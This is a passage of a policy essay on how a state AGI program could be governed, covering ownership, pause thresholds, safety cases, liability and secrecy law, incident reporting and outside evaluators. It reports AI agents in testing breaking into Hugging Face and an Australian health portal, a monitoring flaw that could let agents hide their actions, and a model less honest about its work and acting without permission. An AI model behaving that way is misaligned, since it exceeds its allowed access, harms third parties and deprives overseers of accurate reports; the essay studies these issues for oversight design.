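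Bostrom also asks to whom a project would answer. An American state project would exclude 95.8 percent of the world's population from ownership and influence, although an accident could affect them. He compares state ownership with global share ownership using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has an equal share and 1 when one person has everything. He calculates 0.96 for a project owned equally by all Americans and estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for global share ownership. Both are extremely unequal. The comparison also treats a vote and a share as similar kinds of influence, but after an accident, voters who fear for their safety may ask different questions from shareholders who want a return.

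The dual veto is better than a single director if the company and the government judge a model independently. If both rely on the same evidence, they can make the same mistake, like three engineers who rely on one inspection. Bostrom accepts that if AI advanced very quickly, ordinary regulation would be too slow, and officials might have to work inside the company or partner with it. They would then share its deadlines and much of its information, and after a failure each side could defend itself by saying that the other had agreed.

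Some of Bostrom's protections for investors would also weaken public control. The government might commit itself never to nationalize the company, and the company might keep data centers abroad or list its shares in a country with few disclosure rules. Bostrom sees share ownership by politicians and other powerful people as an advantage because they would defend the company against confiscation, but they might also defend it in a safety inquiry.

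Bostrom doesn't choose between one company and several. If there were several, a company that released a dangerous model could say that a competitor would otherwise have released one first. A single company wouldn't have that excuse, but the government might have helped it become the only one by waiving antitrust law and restricting its competitors' access to chips. Those officials could then hardly claim that they had nothing to do with the company's accident.

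## Safety rules, secrecy and incident reports in a state AGI program

Whoever owned the laboratory, most decisions in a state AGI program would be routine, such as whether a test result was good enough for training to continue, whether to classify a report, and whether a model's odd behavior counted as an incident. The director could design the procedures for these decisions to prevent accidents or to protect herself from blame. The closest evidence comes from lawsuits over a vaccine and a bomber, and from private companies, mainly OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and its competitor Anthropic.

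### Thresholds that stop the work

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has promised to take certain precautions. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model with "Critical" capability could open up unprecedented routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must also have safeguards during its development.

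A program has to test its models often enough to notice when one crosses a threshold. Companies often schedule these tests by effective compute, which counts both computing power and improvements in algorithms. Hastings-Woodhouse reported in 2025 that OpenAI's policy required tests whenever effective compute doubled, Anthropic's whenever it quadrupled, and Google DeepMind's whenever it grew sixfold. If a state program increased its effective compute 64 times, it would run six rounds of tests on OpenAI's schedule, three on Anthropic's and two on Google DeepMind's. Hastings-Woodhouse also wants staff to report a dangerous ability well before it reaches the level at which they must stop, so that leaders have time to act.

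OpenAI slowed its training in August 2026 when a model came close to a threshold. Early evidence suggested that its next model, Astra, might have Critical abilities in cybersecurity. The month before, agents OpenAI was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding it for completing tasks) for two weeks on the models it planned to deploy, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. The break-in might have persuaded OpenAI to stop even without a threshold, so it is unclear from this case how much the threshold contributed.

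OpenAI also adopted a more precise rule. When its monitoring system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity.

Suppose the system raises 100 such alerts in a month. Within half an hour, staff can show that 90 are false, and one of the other ten is a real attack. Under OpenAI's rule, they pause ten times, nine of them unnecessarily, and interrupt the attack. If they had to carry on until someone confirmed a violation, they would avoid the nine unnecessary pauses, but the attack would continue. OpenAI's rule gives a busy engineer a reason to call an alert false just before the half hour is up, so somebody else should recheck a sample of the dismissed alerts.

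The rule can't help with actions that the monitoring system misses. METR and Redwood Research, two safety nonprofits, each sent a researcher into OpenAI that summer. The researchers found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws affecting its working safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes.

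### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The change had a precedent. Hastings-Woodhouse noted in 2025 that the policy already let Anthropic lower its own required safeguards if a less cautious developer was outpacing it. The argument for such an exception is serious, because if the careful company stops alone, a careless one may build the dangerous model instead. But outsiders can't check whether a company's lead was significant as easily as they can see whether it has paused. The company estimates its own lead and has a reason to find it too small.

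Hastings-Woodhouse thinks a single government project would have an advantage because no domestic competitor could undercut its pause thresholds. But the rule could still make an exception for foreign rivals. If it allowed the director to continue whenever China was close behind, each decision to pause would depend on an intelligence estimate that the public couldn't read.

### Safety cases before training

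A threshold sets the point at which staff take precautions, and a safety case is supposed to show that those precautions are good enough. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) trace safety cases to safety-critical industries, which used them long before AI companies did. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends them to the decision to develop a system, and takes "safe enough" to mean that the system doesn't pose an unacceptable risk.

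Somebody therefore has to decide how much risk is acceptable. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects reactor designers to show that a large core meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years. For 100 such reactors, that would mean less than one meltdown a century. Engineers can estimate the figure because they know a good deal about how often pumps and valves fail. No comparable records exist for AI models that deceive their testers, and Hastings-Woodhouse points out that the government's AI Risk Management Framework doesn't set specific limits on risk.

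On September 28, 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and incident investigations. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers would track whether a model recognized that it was being tested, and set levels at which this would block further training. They would also keep tamper-proof records of agents' actions.

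The proposal applies only to reinforcement learning, so it wouldn't cover a decision to release a model to hospitals. Hastings-Woodhouse would require safety cases before and after the initial training, before the project's own staff used the model, and before anyone gave it access to more systems, data or computing power.

The two proposals also differ on what to do when nobody can write a convincing safety case. Hastings-Woodhouse would stop the project. OpenAI would let training continue with the best documentation available while it worked toward something better. A director under pressure to win a race would probably prefer OpenAI's version, because after an accident she could produce extensive documentation and point out that the project had admitted in advance that it fell short of proof.

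### A real test or a defensive record

The director could use the same safety case to find out whether a model was dangerous or to show later that she had been careful. How she used it would depend largely on who could reject the safety case and whether evidence could overturn it.

Suppose a dangerous model has an even chance of passing each of ten independent tests, so that on average it passes five. If the engineers choose which results to include after seeing all ten, they can include only the passes and give the director a file with about five good results and nothing false in it. If the board chose the tests beforehand and required the model to pass all ten, it would have only one chance in 1,024 of passing, but the file could have the same title and signatures.

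Under OpenAI's guidelines, the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist approve a training run. Staff would also record their dissents in a pre-mortem, in which they imagine that the project has failed and explain why. The AI commentator thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would like the board and members of the technical staff to have a veto too, because all three approvers come from one level of management. The approvers know the models well, but they work for a company that wants the models finished.

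OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) announced that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and again before release. The company's decisions "may be reviewed" with an internal advisory group and overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The word "may" leaves open whether anyone outside management has to see a particular decision, so "must" would be safer in a statute for a state AGI program.

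In September OpenAI scrapped the planned release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed that it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission. This is good evidence that OpenAI's tests aren't only for show. But Sam Altman, the chief executive, also described the decision as normal business because users wouldn't have liked the model, so the decision is weaker evidence about who could block a release that customers wanted and safety staff feared.

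Even a strict procedure depends on the people who carry it out. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left the company and argued in *The Atlantic* in October that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. According to The News' *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, he blames the culture rather than a missing rule, and wants AI labs to have layers of protection against human error like those at nuclear plants and busy airports. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

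### How the law can discourage precise rules

The patients' right to sue the government over a failed model would come from the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946. The act's discretionary function exception bars suits over officials' policy judgments, even bad ones.

In 1979 Kevan Berkovitz, who was two months old, caught polio from a dose of oral polio vaccine. The disease paralyzed him almost completely, and he couldn't breathe without a respirator. His family sued the government, arguing that one agency had licensed the vaccine without first receiving test data that the regulations required, and that another had released the batch although it failed to meet safety standards.

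In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), decided two weeks before *Boyle*, the Supreme Court unanimously allowed the case to go ahead. A court has to ask two questions:

1. Did a statute, regulation or policy specifically prescribe what the employee had to do? If so, and the employee did something else, the exception doesn't apply, because there was no choice to make.
2. If the employee did have a choice, was it the kind of judgment that the exception protects, meaning one based on public policy?

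The family still had to prove that the agencies had broken their rules. Three years later, in *United States v. Gaubert*, the Court made vague rules safer for the government by adding that when the rules give an official discretion, judges should presume that she used it for policy reasons.

Lawyers for a state AGI program might therefore compare two drafts of its release rule. The first bars the release of any model that deceives its testers in more than 2 percent of tests. The second lets the director release a model when she judges that its benefits outweigh its risks. Suppose the program released a model that had deceived its testers in 3 percent of tests, and the model then shut down the hospitals' computers. If the patients sued, they could probably get past the exception under the precise rule, but the government would have a good chance of getting the case dismissed under the vague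 one.

The wording of a rule also matters. OpenAI "expects" its staff to pause after 30 minutes. If a government manual used the same word, a court would first have to decide whether the pause was mandatory or advisory.

Political exposure, by contrast, favors precise rules. When Congress asks the director why she released the model, "it scored 1.4 percent and the limit was 2" is a much better answer than "I judged that it was safe." Precise rules also carry little legal risk if everyone follows them, since the government generally keeps its immunity when an employee does what a mandatory rule requires. The government, not the director, would pay any damages, so legal pressure would reach her mainly through the program's lawyers. We can only guess how strong that pressure would be.

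A rule that requires ten specific tests but leaves the release decision to the director could satisfy both the lawyers and the politicians without making anyone safer. The director would have ten results to show Congress, and patients could sue if she skipped a test but probably not if she ignored a bad result. To avoid this, Congress could attach a fixed consequence to a failed test and compensate victims through a separate fund, as it does for nuclear accidents. The fund would reduce the lawyers' objection to precise rules, but it would also remove some of the fear of lawsuits that encourages people to follow the rules.

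### The secret report on a bomber

In October 1948 an Air Force B-29 on a flight to test secret electronic equipment caught fire and crashed near Waycross, Georgia. Nine of the 13 people on board died, including three civilian engineers. The engineers' widows sued and asked for the accident report. The Air Force refused to hand it over, even to the judge, saying that the report concerned a secret mission and secret equipment.

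The Supreme Court sided with the Air Force in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). It held that a judge should not insist on reading evidence, even in private, if there is a reasonable danger that the evidence would expose military secrets. The widows settled for less than the trial court had awarded them.

Decades later, after the Air Force had declassified the report, a daughter of one of the engineers found it. It contained very little about the secret equipment. The investigators had traced the crash to an engine fire and found that the Air Force had not modified the aircraft as its own technical orders required to prevent such fires. Under *Berkovitz*, the government can lose its immunity for breaking that kind of rule.

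The families asked the courts to reopen the case, and an appeals court refused in 2005. It accepted that the Air Force might have meant to protect details of the bomber and its mission, so the report doesn't prove that anyone lied. But a judge who read the report's few pages could have separated the information an enemy might have wanted from the error the widows needed to know about.

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in December 2009 and Presidents Trump and Biden left in place, forbids officials to classify information in order to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, or to prevent embarrassment. The ban is hard to enforce because it depends on the official's motive. After an accident in a state AGI program, almost any report would describe a weakness that an attacker could use, so an official who wanted to avoid embarrassment would also have a legitimate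 reason to classify it. The order lets people with authorized access challenge a classification, and others can request a review, but an outsider has to know enough to ask for the right document.

The program could reduce this problem by writing a classified report on how to reproduce the fault and a separate public report. The public report would state when staff first noticed the fault, which tests they had run, who approved the model, whether anyone broke a rule, and whether the fault still existed. An attacker would learn little from the approval date, even though publishing it could be very embarrassing for the program.

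According to Semafor's *View*, the White House has asked leading AI laboratories to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release so that it can assess their cybersecurity risks, but it doesn't plan to publish the details of its assessment framework. Critics object that nobody approves drugs or cars by secret methods. The columnist replies that there isn't much to hide yet, since nobody knows how to certify a model as safe. The columnist adds that knowing early what models can do may help the government with cyber operations that it would keep secret anyway.

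Secrecy can also protect the test itself, because a developer that knew the exact questions could train a model to answer them. The guards at Y-12 had a similar advantage, having seen their questions in advance. But an exam board can keep its questions secret and still publish the subjects, the pass mark and the number of candidates who failed. A state program that kept even its pass mark secret could lower it without outsiders noticing.

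### When an agent enters someone else's computer

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists the hacking of an Australian government website among the admissions that followed the attack on Hugging Face in July, so at least a few weeks passed between the access and the public admission.

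If the delay happened because the company didn't notice what its agent had done, the company needs better monitoring. If the company noticed and waited, it needs a stricter duty to tell the people affected. Either way, the Australian government would lose time it could have used to check whose records were at risk. To find out which happened, a parliament would have to ask when anyone at the company first knew and when the company first told the government, since it couldn't learn either from an apology for the incident.

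OpenAI has since supported a legal duty to disclose such events. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, calls for "prompt written notice" to affected parties when a model in development or testing gets around another organization's security without authorization and materially accesses, alters or destroys protected systems or confidential information. That would cover a serious intrusion into a health insurance portal. But the proposal doesn't define "prompt" or "materially," and a company facing an embarrassing disclosure would have a reason to interpret both words in its own favor.

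Huijts argues in *Pacing Frontier AI Models* that the EU's AI rules, including the duty to report incidents, generally don't apply to internal research models. The rules might therefore not cover an agent that escaped during a test, even if it damaged someone else's computers.

The number of incidents also depends on who counts them. California's attorney general said that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control, while thezvi mentions "tens of thousands of incidents" in connection with a Florida lawsuit. The figures may measure different things. thezvi would count an incident as soon as a model intends or attempts something forbidden, even if a safeguard stops it. The count would be much larger, but engineers would also learn about failures before anyone got hurt, as they do from pilots' reports. The director of a state program might resist this wider definition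 because every attempt her safeguards stopped would add to the count and make them look worse.

### Reports, deadlines and investigators

The Super Intelligence Force is to review incident reporting and recommend improvements under existing authorities, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. That limits what the Force can do about private companies, since a broad new duty to report would probably need an act of Congress. In a state AGI program, the president could order its employees to report incidents.

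Someone writing incident-reporting rules for a state AGI program might start with a fixed deadline. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after they discover it, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Under a rule like this, officials can't hold a report past the deadline to wait for a busy news day. But the deadline runs from the discovery of the incident, not from its start. If a program takes 40 days to notice that its agent has entered a hospital's computers and reports it three days later, it has met a 15-day deadline and left the hospital exposed for 43 days. Requiring continuous monitoring as well would make it harder for a program to benefit from not looking for incidents.

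Protecting employees who report problems would help when managers don't know about a problem or don't want to know. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the law protects employees of government contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, but this is hard to prove when experts disagree about whether the danger exists. One proposal would protect anyone who reasonably believed that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. She recommends copying the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where a three-person panel, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, hears technical disagreements and the employee can appeal.

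A dispute at OpenAI shows why employees need to know in advance what they may say. In early October 2026 the company dismissed three safety researchers, including Tomek Korbak, who had been its main technical contact with METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak says the company told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing (*OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, The Indian Express, 2026). OpenAI says an investigation found that all three had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and it denies dismissing them for raising concerns (*OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, Financial Express).

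Outsiders can't tell who is right. If OpenAI's account is accurate, the company had good reason to act, but other employees might still become afraid to talk to investigators. In a state program, an employee who told the wrong person about a safety problem could go to prison as well as lose her job. A written list of who is cleared to hear about safety problems, and what she may tell them, would protect both her and the secrets.

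Outside investigators could check what the program reported if they had security clearances and could publish at least some of their findings. In their summer review, METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the reviewers couldn't independently disclose what it removed.

Apollo Research, one of four organizations that signed agreements with OpenAI in November, got better terms. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. This resembles the ban on classifying documents to prevent embarrassment, but Apollo has seen the missing evidence and can explain how its removal affects the conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can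 establish it independently, but if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. thezvi still considers the access narrower than what Altman promised in September, which was the same access employees have.

| Design | What it adds | How officials could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed deadlines | A date that anyone can check | Define incidents narrowly or monitor too little |
| Protected reports | Problems that managers missed or ignored | Punish the employee for something else |
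| Cleared outside investigators | A check on the program's own account | Choose friendly investigators, limit their access or redact their findings |

A state AGI program would need independent investigators, protection for employees who report problems, and deadlines for answering their reports, because each depends on the others. Investigators need employees to be able to talk to them safely, and employees' reports are easier to ignore if nobody has a deadline for answering them. The director shouldn't appoint the investigators, and they should be able to tell Congress when she removes something from a report. Cleared members of Congress could then read the missing passage and decide whether it contained a secret or only a mistake.

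In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sees signs that large majorities in both chambers might support whistleblower protections and mandatory incident reports to Congress. Without the president's agreement, supporters would need 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House to overcome a veto. The president could impose similar rules on a state program much sooner by executive order, but a successor could revoke them just as quickly.
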